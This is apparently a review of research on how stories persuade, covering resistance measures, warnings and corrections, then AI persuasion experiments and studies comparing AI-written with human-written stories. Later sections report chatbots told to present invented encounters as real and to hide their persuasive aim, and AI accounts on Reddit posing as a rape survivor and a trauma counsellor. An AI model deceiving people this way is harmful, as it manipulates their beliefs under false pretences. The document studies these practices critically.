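Xu and colleagues tested the same two texts on three groups of Americans. One was a story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other, which had no characters or plot, argued for public investment in childcare. The table shows, in standard deviations, how readers of the story differed from readers of the other text.

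| Sample | Participants | Counterarguing | Transportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults chosen to resemble the US population | 1,747 | 0.16 higher | 0.12 lower |
| State legislators | 297 | 0.32 higher | no difference |
| Volunteers from an online research platform | 500 | no significant difference | 0.34 higher |

Only the online volunteers responded roughly as the theory predicts, but they did not object significantly less to the story. Xu and colleagues point out that much of the research on stories relies on similar volunteers or on students, so its conclusions may not hold for other people. The volunteers read the texts in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many schools and childcare centres, which may have changed how they responded to a story about childcare.

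The story explained outright which policies would help families like Alisha and Jason's, which may be why it provoked objections. But more counterarguing did not always mean less persuasion. In the national sample, the story raised support for the policies among people who had initially opposed them, compared with the other text. Among legislators, it lowered intention to promote the policies, apparently because of Republicans who had opposed them from the start.

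### Measuring counterarguing and reactance

One of the two main ways researchers measure counterarguing is thought listing, which Green and Brock tried with readers of "Murder at the Mall". It records what people objected to, but it misses objections that they forgot or didn't bother to write down. Researchers who sort the thoughts may also misjudge what a comment is criticizing. A reader who writes "What an idiot" is criticizing Marta but agreeing with the message about smoke alarms. Green and Appel warn that absorbed readers may argue with a character while accepting the story as a whole.

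Thought listing can also create the resistance it is meant to detect. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which researchers told people that a persuasive message was coming. People usually moved towards the message's position before it arrived, by 0.37 standard deviations. This shift disappeared in four studies that asked people to list their thoughts first.

The alternative is a rating scale. Participants rate how far statements apply to them, for example that they found themselves thinking of ways they disagreed. Scales are quick to use and easy to compare across studies, but they don't record what the objections were. The statements also come close to asking whether people agree with the message. In the three samples of Xu and colleagues, counterarguing scores correlated with support for the policies at −.66, −.88 and −.72, which suggests that the scale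 partly measures the opinion itself.

Researchers usually measure reactance as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies, mostly to test the effects of language that threatens people's freedom to choose. Such language increased anger (*r* = .21) and negative thoughts (*r* = .17). Anger and negative thoughts were each associated with less persuasion (*r* = −.23 and −.18, respectively).

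Anger is hard to interpret after a story because readers may be angry with a character rather than the author. Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi measured anger in a 2010 experiment but dropped it from their analysis because they doubted its validity for narratives. They kept the items about the message, such as whether the show had tried to force its opinions on the viewer.

None of these measures would identify a reader who finds a story mawkish. Appel (2022), in *Affective resistance to narrative persuasion*, measured this reaction by asking people how silly, oversentimental, corny, cheesy, authentic and genuine a video seemed. In one experiment, 259 people watched a commercial with or without a story. In one story, a toddler refuses to say "auto", the German for "car", and then says "Audi" when he sees one. The story commercials seemed cornier, averaging 3.87 against 2.88 for the car and 3.42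 against 2.80 for a tablet computer. People liked the two kinds of commercial about equally, and in a mediation analysis, the corniness of the stories cancelled out their other advantages. The experiment shows that a story can provoke a kind of resistance that a counterarguing scale was not designed to detect. It doesn't show that stories seem cornier than arguments, because the commercials without a story mostly showed the product to music.

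The choice of measure also affects how much of stories' persuasive advantage could be due to lower resistance. Multiplying the reduction in resistance by the correlation between resistance and opinion gives a rough estimate. With a correlation of −.2, typical of reactance, the estimate is 0.213 × 0.2, or about 0.04 standard deviations. This is less than a third of the immediate advantage of 0.14 that Oschatz and Marker found for stories over non-narrative messages. With a correlation of −.7, as on the counterarguing scale of Xu and colleagues, the estimate is 0.15, which would explain the whole advantage. Both estimates are on the high side because they assume that the whole correlation reflects resistance changing opinions.

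### When a story helps or hurts its facts

Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Strategic Storytelling*, found that putting facts into a story sometimes makes them less persuasive, which would not happen if the only effect of stories were to reduce people's objections. In one of their three experiments, 397 American adults read either strong or weak facts about an invented mobile phone called Moonstone. Half of each group read only the facts, and the other half read a story that contained them.

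The story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so. A second experiment with the phone and a third about an invented flu medicine gave similar results. The third measured whether people would give their email address to learn more.

Krause and Rucker tested two explanations of why stories persuade. A story might draw attention to a message's good points and away from its bad ones, in which case it shouldn't make strong facts less persuasive. Or it might make people think less carefully about all the facts. That would help weak facts, because people would be less likely to notice their flaws, but it would hurt strong facts, which people usually find convincing when they think about them carefully. The results support the second explanation.

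A story can make strong facts less persuasive and weak facts less damaging by reducing the weight readers give to the facts. Suppose someone's opinion of a smoke alarm starts at 4 on a 7-point scale. If they weighed the facts fully, strong ones would raise it to 6 and weak ones would lower it to 2. If a story halves the weight they give to the facts, the scores are 5 instead of 6 and 3 instead of 2. If the reader also enjoys the story, both scores may rise a little, so the score for strong facts won't always be lower than it would be without the story.

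This fits Green and Brock's suggestion that stories could help speakers who lack good arguments. It also means that the result of comparing a story with an argument depends on how strong the argument's facts are. Stories might seem more persuasive than arguments if a study tested only weak facts, but less persuasive if it tested only strong ones.

Strong facts need not lose persuasive power when they are put in a story. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, found that advertisers can avoid this loss by grouping the arguments together within the story instead of scattering them through it. Grouping made people think more carefully about the arguments without making them less absorbed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a plot leaves no attention for judging claims, since readers apparently did both.

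The stories in these experiments contain stated facts. Green and Appel suggest that transportation matters more when a story persuades through events alone, and that careful thought matters more when characters state the claims. The strength of the facts may therefore make little difference to how persuasive a story like Marta's is.

### Warnings before the message

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them, or what position the message will take. It works fairly well against ordinary persuasive appeals. Across 17 studies, Wood and Quinn found that people who were warned were less persuaded than people who got the same message without a warning (*d* = −0.38).

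The effect of warnings depended heavily on how much the topic mattered to the audience. Six experiments varied this, for example by telling students that their university would introduce a new exam either soon or years later. Warnings had a large effect when the topic mattered (−0.92) and almost none when it did not (−0.01). They also had no detectable effect in three studies that distracted people between the warning and the message. The content of the warning made little difference. The effect was −0.45 when the warning mentioned only the intent to persuade, and −0.42 when it gave only the topic and position. Wood and Quinn conclude that warnings work mainly by prompting people to prepare objections and strengthen their existing views.

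If so, warnings may be less effective against stories, where objections are less useful and the topic may not be obvious. The distraction studies seem to support this, but only by analogy, because the distraction in them came before the message, while a plot distracts people during it.

Appel directly tested a warning on stories in a second experiment with 218 people. They watched one of two commercials, each about three minutes long. In the insurance company's commercial, a father hides his unemployment from his daughter. In the fast-food chain's commercial, a boy courts a girl with hamburgers. Before watching, some people read an interview in which a PR manager said he used strong emotions to manipulate viewers into liking the brand. The others read an interview with a director who said he wanted to immerse and move his audience.

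The warning lowered transportation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised corniness by 0.34, but had no significant effect on counterarguing. Viewers who had read it liked the commercial slightly less (*d* = 0.27). Its effect on attitudes to the brand (0.23) was not statistically significant, and intentions to buy were practically unchanged.

The evidence does not show that warnings protect people less from stories than from arguments. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on brand attitudes runs from about zero to 0.5, which includes the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for appeals. Appel did not include an argument for comparison, and the director's interview may have made the other group more absorbed than usual. Hardly anyone knew the brands, so few viewers had an opinion to defend. An experiment that tested a story and a content-matched argument, each with and without a warning, on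 a topic people care about would settle the question.

Warnings about accuracy have also worked poorly. In a 2006 experiment by Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio, which Green and Appel describe, people read stories with factual errors, such as a character calling St Petersburg the capital of Russia. Readers repeated such errors in a later test even though the researchers had warned them that some of the information might be wrong. This effect may not be specific to stories, since people in a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues gave more wrong answers after reading false facts in lists than in stories.

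### Recognising the intent to persuade

People can also notice persuasive intent without a warning. For arguments, most of the evidence comes from studies of warnings and forceful language, both of which make the intent more obvious and increase resistance.

For stories, the evidence is weaker and fits the theory less well. Appel describes an experiment by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi in which people saw less persuasive intent in a narrative than in a non-narrative message, which supports the idea that stories disguise their intent to persuade. But among those who received the narrative, noticing this intent was unrelated to counterarguing and did not predict what they intended to do. Those who noticed it more were also more transported into the story.

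Green and Appel report that Ratcliff and Sun found lower resistance to narratives even when the persuasive intent was obvious. They also cite a review of health stories in which openly persuasive ones could still be effective. Hidden intent therefore seems to be at most one reason people resist stories less. A stronger test would vary how obvious the intent is in the same story and in a matching argument.

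### Being told that a story is fiction

Readers of a story labeled "fiction" know that the events need not have happened. The closest equivalent for an argument would be a note that its evidence was invented, which would give readers a good reason to reject it. Marta's story could be accurate about smoke alarms even if its events were invented.

Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference to transportation or beliefs, and Green and Appel report that most later studies also found no effect on transportation. Braddock and Dillard compared the persuasive effects of fictional and factual narratives across studies and found mixed results.

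The label may still change how critically people read. In a 2006 study by Green and colleagues, participants read a narrative labelled as either fact or fiction. Those given the fact label scrutinised its arguments more closely, at least among people who don't usually enjoy effortful thinking. A fiction label could therefore make some readers less careful. Readers also tend to generalise from a story that may not be representative. Strange and Leung told some participants that a story about a student dropping out of school was not typical, and it still influenced their beliefs about why students drop out.

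### Corrections afterwards

Corrections to ordinary false claims often work only partly. People may accept that a claim was false and still feel less favourable towards its target, an effect researchers call a belief echo.

Something similar happens with stories. In a 2011 experiment by Green and John Donahue, people read a story and then learned that it was false. Some heard that the author had deliberately deceived them, and others that the errors were accidental. Readers thought badly of the deceptive author, but in every condition their attitudes were still closer to the story's position than those of a control group. This fits the weak effect of fiction labels, which give readers much the same information before they read.

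Most of the other work Green and Appel review concerns whether a correction should itself be a story. In a 2019 study of misleading claims about "natural" tobacco, corrections in story form reduced false beliefs, particularly when they had an emotional ending. In a 2020 set of experiments by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, narrative and non-narrative corrections worked equally well, though all the corrections were under 150 words, which left little room for a plot.

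Neither line of research shows whether false beliefs are harder to correct when they come from a story. To find out, researchers would have to put the same false claim in a story and in a content-matched argument, correct both in the same words, and measure how much of each effect remained.

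## Tests of AI persuasion, and how storytelling fares in them

Storytelling brought no measurable benefit in the largest AI persuasion experiments that tested it. Chatbots instructed to tell stories changed people's opinions about as much as chatbots instructed simply to be persuasive, and less than those instructed to supply facts. But the participants were chatting about politics, and none read a finished story.

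### How researchers test AI persuasion

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The police should use live facial recognition in public places." Researchers then randomly assign them to groups. One group reads a message from a language model or chats with a model instructed to persuade them. A control group might chat with a model about cats. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the first group averages 70 out of 100 and the control group averages 62, the estimated persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. The first rating makes this estimate more precise because most of the differences between people's final ratings were already there at the start.

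*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Its control group read static information cards rather than doing an unrelated task, while the other participants talked to a model. The researchers measured changes in beliefs and behaviour, and separately counted how often the model used manipulative cues, because a model can use such cues without changing what people believe or do.

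*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Some people chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the same case. The chats raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections, so its advantage may come from the length and format of the exchange rather than from better arguments.

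### What the comparison with human persuaders covers

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 effect sizes from seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither models nor humans had a detectable advantage. Results varied considerably between studies, and the researchers attribute about three-quarters of this variation to real differences rather than chance.

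Most of these messages were arguments or explicit appeals. In one study, the persuader tried to steer people towards particular quiz answers. Others used political conversations, short propaganda texts, messages in favour of vaccination or messages about policy. Only one study used stories, which were about health and 200 to 500 words long. It supplied two of the 12 effect sizes and 734 of the participants, or about 4%. The average is therefore weak evidence about stories. It also compares models with humans rather than stories with arguments, and models could match humans at writing both even if one format were much more persuasive than the other.

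From reading the seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues got the impression that the human messages tended to be more vivid and personal, while the models relied more on analysis and information. They did not test this, but they suggest that models may be less effective where persuasion depends on emotion or an authentic story.

The researchers tested whether models fare better in conversation than with a single message, which matters because most stories are single messages. On its own, this difference was small and not significant, with single messages behind by 0.05. It grew to 0.49 when the researchers also accounted for the topic and the model. But that analysis estimates five differences from only 12 effect sizes, and they warn that it may be fitting noise.

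The models in this meta-analysis range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The finding that AI matches human persuaders is therefore about older systems.

### Storytelling as one of eight instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared storytelling with other ways of persuading. Their three experiments, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, included 42,357 adults in Britain, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. In each chat, a participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

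In most of the persuasive chats, the researchers gave the model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others described specific strategies, and the last described all six and let the model mix them.

For the storytelling prompt, the model played a canvasser who specialises in narrative persuasion. It had to begin with a brief story about someone it had supposedly spoken to online, include emotional details, and invite the user to share similar experiences. It also had to work relevant facts into its stories and end with one about a better future. If the topic were smoke alarms, the model might spend two or three sentences on a mother it had supposedly met online who put her alarm's battery in the TV remote, then ask whether the user had ever done the same and cite some figures on house fires.

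The table compares each prompt with the basic one, in percentage points. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used the strongest set of models in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3).

| Instruction to the model | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments | Difference, third experiment | Factual claims per chat, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
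| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Point to what other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the user's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Compared with the control group, the basic prompt changed opinions by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60. Instructing the chatbot to tell stories added nothing to the basic prompt's effect, so the storytelling chats still changed opinions by a little over 8 points.

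The estimate for storytelling is precise because it comes from about 9,700 storytelling chats and 10,000 basic ones. Its standard error of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.4 points. Human-made stories are more persuasive than non-narrative messages by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions in these experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, the same advantage would be nearly 4 points, far outside the interval. This comparison is loose because the basic chats were not arguments matched to the stories in content. Models given the basic prompt could use any approach, including anecdotes.

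The estimated effect of storytelling varied across the four sets of chats that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, two from the first experiment and one from each of the others. The estimates were −0.64, +0.75, +0.32 and −0.80. None differs significantly from zero, but together they vary somewhat more than chance would usually produce, so the effect of a storytelling prompt may depend on the model or the topic. The lowest estimate comes from the experiment with the strongest models, so weak models do not explain the null result.

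### The link with factual claims

The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each chat, 466,769 in all. Its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. On average, each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points.

This could explain why storytelling did no better than the basic prompt. If facts are what change people's minds in a political chat, storytelling had little advantage, because in the first two experiments its chats contained only slightly more claims than basic ones (3.5 compared with 3.4 in the second).

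The third experiment fits this account less well. Storytelling chats contained 2.6 more claims than basic ones, which should have made them about 0.8 points more persuasive, but they were 0.8 points less persuasive, although that difference could be due to chance. The prompt to point to what other people think is a clearer exception. It nearly tripled the number of claims but made the chats slightly less persuasive, so the kind of claim evidently matters as well as the number.

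The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own. They assigned the prompts at random, but in the information prompt they also told the model to cite studies, address misconceptions and sound authoritative, any of which might persuade people. The evidence that facts persuade is still fairly strong, because persuasion and the number of claims also rose together when the researchers changed the model or trained it to be more persuasive. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions.

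With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims but was less accurate, with 62% of its claims correct compared with 78% under the other prompts. Accuracy is harder to define for the storytelling chats. The model's opening story presented an invented online encounter as real. A fact-checker can look up a figure on house fires but can't check what a stranger supposedly told a chatbot, so a story can mislead people without lowering a model's accuracy score.

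### Why a finished story might work differently

The theory of transportation concerns absorption in a story, but the experiments test a style of political conversation that leaves little time to become absorbed. A reader of Marta's story can follow her without interruption from Sunday until she is standing on the lawn. In a chat, the user has to stop and write a reply every minute or so, and the model asks about the user's own life before moving on to facts and another story.

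Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure transportation, so it is unknown whether the stories absorbed anyone. After the chat, participants rated how enjoyable it was, how much they had learned, how strong the arguments were and whether they felt understood. The null result would count against the theory only if the stories absorbed people without persuading them, and they may never have absorbed anyone.

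Participants also had good reason to be on their guard. Just before the chat, they rated a political position three times and wrote down why they held their view. The chatbot then raised the same subject. The researchers had told it to hide its aim, but many people could have guessed it. Writing down their reasons may also have prepared them to object, much as a warning does. These problems apply to every prompt, but they could hurt storytelling most if stories persuade partly because they don't seem like attempts to persuade.

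Having an AI tell the stories may also have made them less persuasive. The consent form mentioned that participants might talk to an AI, which may have made a story about a recent online acquaintance less believable. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that storytelling and similar strategies may be at a disadvantage when an AI uses them, for instance if people see it as less empathic than a human. They add that their results do not show these strategies to be less effective in general.

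A finished story would have a disadvantage, however, because it can't respond to the reader. The researchers asked some people to read a single persuasive message of about 200 words instead of chatting. GPT-4o's messages changed opinions by 6.1 points and its chats by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A story might lose the benefit of conversation but gain that of uninterrupted reading. The experiments can't show which matters more, because the researchers used the eight prompts, including the storytelling one, only in chats.

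The comparison could also change over time. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's chats remained. That estimate combines all the prompts, so it does not show whether opinions changed by stories lasted longer than opinions changed by facts.

### Opinions and actions

The eight prompts were ranked by their effect on opinions, and a ranking by their effect on actions could look different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, an overlapping team, asked chatbots to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, chatting with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points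 compared with a control group.

That experiment compared eight strategies. The information prompt was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. In the first experiment, people who reported learning more from a type of chat also changed their opinions more, but were no more likely to sign.

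Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They estimated the correlation at .18, but with only eight strategies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −.6 to .8. The finding that facts lose their advantage is better supported than the claim that the two effects are unrelated.

Human-made stories have a more consistent advantage in changing intentions than in changing beliefs, so a chatbot that tells stories might do no better on an opinion scale and still get more people to act. The petition experiment did not test this, because none of its eight strategies was storytelling. Emotional activation is perhaps the closest, but a model can arouse emotion without telling a story. The differences between strategies were also fairly small, so even a successful storytelling prompt might add only a few points.

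### How far the advantage of facts extends

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues also found that information-based prompts made AI models more persuasive, according to Chen and colleagues. The study examined 27 persuasive strategies in AI conversations with voters in three elections.

Chen and colleagues compared the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain instruction to persuade, and found that it did not help every model. The prompt increased the effect of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.4 to 18.2 percentage points, but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7. Averaged over four models, it made little difference. They used only two political issues, compared with 707 in the earlier work, so their results may depend more on the topic. Still, if the same instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less so, a single average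 for storytelling may not predict how a new model will do.

### Other meanings of "narrative"

Some research on AI explanations uses the word "narrative" for texts that are not stories. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions with the help of GPT-4o. One task was to judge whether a student would pass a class from details such as study time, absences and past failures. Some people saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation in ordinary prose, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

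People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance, and none of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Further analysis suggested that accuracy did not improve because people given an explanation also followed the model more often when it was wrong. They seemed less able to tell good predictions from bad ones.

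These explanations gave reasons for a prediction and had no plot or characters, so they are arguments in the sense used for Marta's two texts. The experiment is evidence that fluent reasons can make people rely more on an AI, but it doesn't show whether stories do.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people read a statement by a language model or debate a controversial topic with one. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the models moved towards the participants' positions. Changes of position, by participants or models, were most likely in exchanges where participants told personal stories.

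The stories in this result came from participants, who chose when to tell them and may have done so when they were already reconsidering their view, so it isn't evidence that a chatbot's stories persuade people. But it does suggest that a storytelling chatbot could have an effect by getting users to tell their own stories. Strange and Leung similarly proposed that readers' own memories may help persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues combined both routes in their storytelling prompt, instructing the model to tell stories and to invite them from users.

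### Invented lives on Reddit

The best-known use of AI-written personal histories took place outside the laboratory. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. One account posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

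The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments were based only on the post. Personalised comments also drew on traits, such as age, gender and political views, that a model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded in the forum. The researchers measured success by the delta, a mark that users award to a comment that has changed their view.

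The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Users and ethicists objected strongly, and the researchers decided not to publish a full paper. A short draft that was already public reported that 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for human commenters was about 3%.

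These figures don't isolate the effect of the invented histories, because the researchers did not randomly assign which comments included a personal story, and the comments also contained arguments. A false identity can also persuade in other ways. Someone who claims to be a trauma counsellor implies expertise as well as experience, and a Black critic of Black Lives Matter may seem more credible because the position is unexpected.

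The comparison with human commenters has further problems. People choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and many write only a sentence or two, while the AI accounts could write a full reply every time. A delta also differs from the outcome in a survey experiment. It is a public award from someone who has asked to be persuaded, and there is no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. To isolate the effect of a personal history, researchers would have to post otherwise identical comments with and without one, which would again deceive people unless they had agreed to take part.

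## Readers' responses to AI-written and human-written stories

Several research teams have compared people's responses to complete stories written by AI and by humans. Most readers cannot tell which is which. AI stories absorbed readers less than human ones in some experiments and more in others. The best evidence on whether AI stories change beliefs comes from tests of a model released in 2023, whose stories were about as persuasive as human ones.

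### AI versions of research stories

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, ran three preregistered experiments with more than 2,000 participants in total, recording their plans before collecting data. They took three human-written stories from earlier social science research and interventions, and had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, write its own version of each from the original studies' descriptions and materials. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports that one story was about 1,100 words long and the other two, both about health, were about 480 words each.

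Chu and Liu varied the true author and the authorship label separately. Their design would need four groups of readers for Marta's story. Two would read the original, and two would read a version ChatGPT wrote from a plot summary. Within each pair, one group would see a label naming a human author and the other would see one naming an AI. Comparing the two texts across both labels gives the effect of the true author, and comparing the labels across both texts gives the effect of who readers believe wrote the story.

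The table shows how the AI versions did against the human ones.

| Study | Transportation | Counterarguing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | similar | lower for AI |
| 2 | lower for AI | similar |
| 3 | similar | lower for AI |

In the abstract of their journal article, Chu and Liu report lower transportation for only one of the three AI stories, the one in the second study. Popular accounts describe a broader difference. Chu and Liu's *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI* says that participants generally found the human stories more transporting, and the University of Florida press release *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) also describes the AI stories as worse at drawing people in. The abstract and the popular accounts could both be accurate if the other two studies leaned the same way without reaching significance, but the abstract's narrower result is the one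 to rely on.

The results in the table do not fit well with the theory that absorption keeps readers from objecting. In the first and third studies, readers objected less to the AI version although it absorbed them no more. In the second, the AI version absorbed them less, but they did not object more. Something other than absorption must have reduced objections. Chu and Liu suggest that GPT-4's command of language and logical coherence made its stories more believable. A story with fewer of what Green and Brock call "false notes" gives readers less to object to. A bland story might also draw fewer objections, because it contains little that anyone would dispute.

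Although the AI stories drew fewer objections, readers generally found them about as persuasive as the human ones. This result is less impressive because the human stories were research materials, and their writers may have been better at designing experiments than at writing fiction. The result also doesn't show how much either version persuaded its readers.

The authorship label had a more consistent effect than the true author. Readers who believed that an AI had written their story were less transported, objected more, and held beliefs less consistent with the story, whoever wrote it. By contrast, labelling a story as fact or fiction has weak effects, so readers apparently mind an artificial author more than invented events. The title of the university's press release overstates the findings because, as Live Science notes, the researchers did not measure what share of people liked or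 disliked the stories.

GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so comparisons of its stories with human-written ones are now mostly of historical interest. The label results depend less on the model, because they also appeared when a human wrote the text.

### Stories from a one-line topic

With only three stories, one unusually good or bad text can determine the result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *I, ChatGPT* through stimulus sampling, which means using many different stories per condition. They collected 100 stories from German students and 100 from ChatGPT.

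Each student had 50 minutes at a computer without internet access to write a story "as entertaining as possible" on a given subject, such as a creative saleswoman. The story needed a title and could not exceed 400 words. In September 2023, ChatGPT received the same 100 prompts without the time limit. The model was GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the GPT-4 that Chu and Liu used.

In the second part of the research, 380 German-speaking adults each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random. Participants were not told about AI until the end. Readers of the students' stories were more transported, averaging 4.90 on the 7-point scale compared with 4.65 for readers of ChatGPT's. The difference was *d* = 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true gap could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

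The two sets of stories scored nearly the same on everything else. Enjoyment averaged 4.89 for the students' stories and 4.94 for ChatGPT's. Both scored 3.59 on appreciation, which covers whether a text is thought-provoking, and readers found them about equally novel. The spread of responses did not differ significantly between the two sets, although the researchers had expected more variation for the students' stories because some students would write much better than others.

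#### Why ChatGPT's stories transported readers less

Appel and colleagues looked for the cause in the stories' wording. They ran all 200 stories through a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as emotion or perception. They had predicted that five of these categories would be linked to transportation.

| Feature (% of words) | Student stories | ChatGPT stories |
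|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| First-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my") | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Words for space, time and motion | 22.2 | 20.1 |
| Positive emotion words | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Negative emotion words | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Words for seeing, hearing and feeling | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The students also wrote longer stories, averaging 406 words, slightly over the limit, compared with 318 for ChatGPT. Longer stories were a little more transporting, but in a mediation analysis neither length, positive emotion, nor words for space, time and motion explained the gap between the students' stories and ChatGPT's.

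Personal pronouns accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gap in transportation. Their share of the text was about 2.55 percentage points lower in the ChatGPT stories people read, and each point was associated with 0.07 points of transportation. Multiplying the two gives 0.18 of the total gap of 0.25. Pronouns keep a reader close to the characters. The final sentence of Marta's story has four of them in 18 words ("She was standing on the lawn in her socks when she noticed she was still holding the remote"). A version that called her "the woman" and described the lawn, the socks and the remote would tell the same events but make her feel more distant.

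Adding pronouns to a story would not necessarily make it more absorbing. Nobody varied the pronouns alone, and they may reflect other things that students did more often. ChatGPT used slightly more of the words for "he" and "she" than the students did, but fewer of those for "I" and "you", which are common in first-person narration and in dialogue. First-person narration alone is a doubtful explanation, since the meta-analysis of health stories that Green and Appel cite found no significant effect of it on transportation. Dialogue is at least as plausible. Adding dialogue to Marta's story would mean having her son shout at her from the stairs instead of reporting that he coughed.

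Readers also rated how strongly they suspected that an AI had written their story. Suspicion averaged 4.52 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for the students', which was not a significant difference. Heavy chatbot users did tell the two apart to some degree, but people with little chatbot experience did not. Readers who suspected an AI had also been less absorbed in their story (*r* = −.18). They had rated their absorption before anyone mentioned AI, so the most likely explanation is that dull stories made people suspect an AI, although some may have been suspicious from the start.

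### Stories that readers preferred from AI

The most prominent recent result, from Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* (2026, *Judgment and Decision Making*), points the other way. They used three human-written stories and a ChatGPT version of each. In the first of their three studies, 1,682 adults (1,498 in an earlier preprint) each read one of the six stories. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the actual author.

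Readers rated the AI stories as more absorbing and of higher quality than the human-written ones. They also gave higher ratings on both measures when they believed that the author was human. Labeling an AI story as AI-written therefore works against its advantage in ratings, while falsely labeling it as human-written adds to that advantage.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reported that people preferred AI stories particularly strongly when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. But AI stories labelled as human would get the highest ratings even if the label had the same effect on both kinds of story. Suppose a human story with an AI label scores 4.0, the AI text adds 0.4 and a human label adds 0.3. The human story then scores 4.3 with an honest label. The AI story scores 4.4 with an honest label and 4.7 with a false one,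 because the human label adds the same 0.3 to either story.

In the other two studies, about 900 adults read both kinds of story and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each, but did no better than chance overall. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI guessed better, as heavy chatbot users did in the German experiment, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not. Having read a lot of chatbot prose seems to help more than having read a lot of novels.

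Only four in ten participants correctly identified the AI stories, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). If accuracy across all the stories was about half, participants must have been right about the human ones roughly six times in ten. That would mean they answered "human" more often than "AI" for both kinds of story. Weisberg thinks people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience.

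Weisberg attributes the higher ratings to AI prose being clearer, more direct and easier to process. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them from what characters said and did. An AI version of Marta's story might end with her resolving never to ignore a chirping alarm again.

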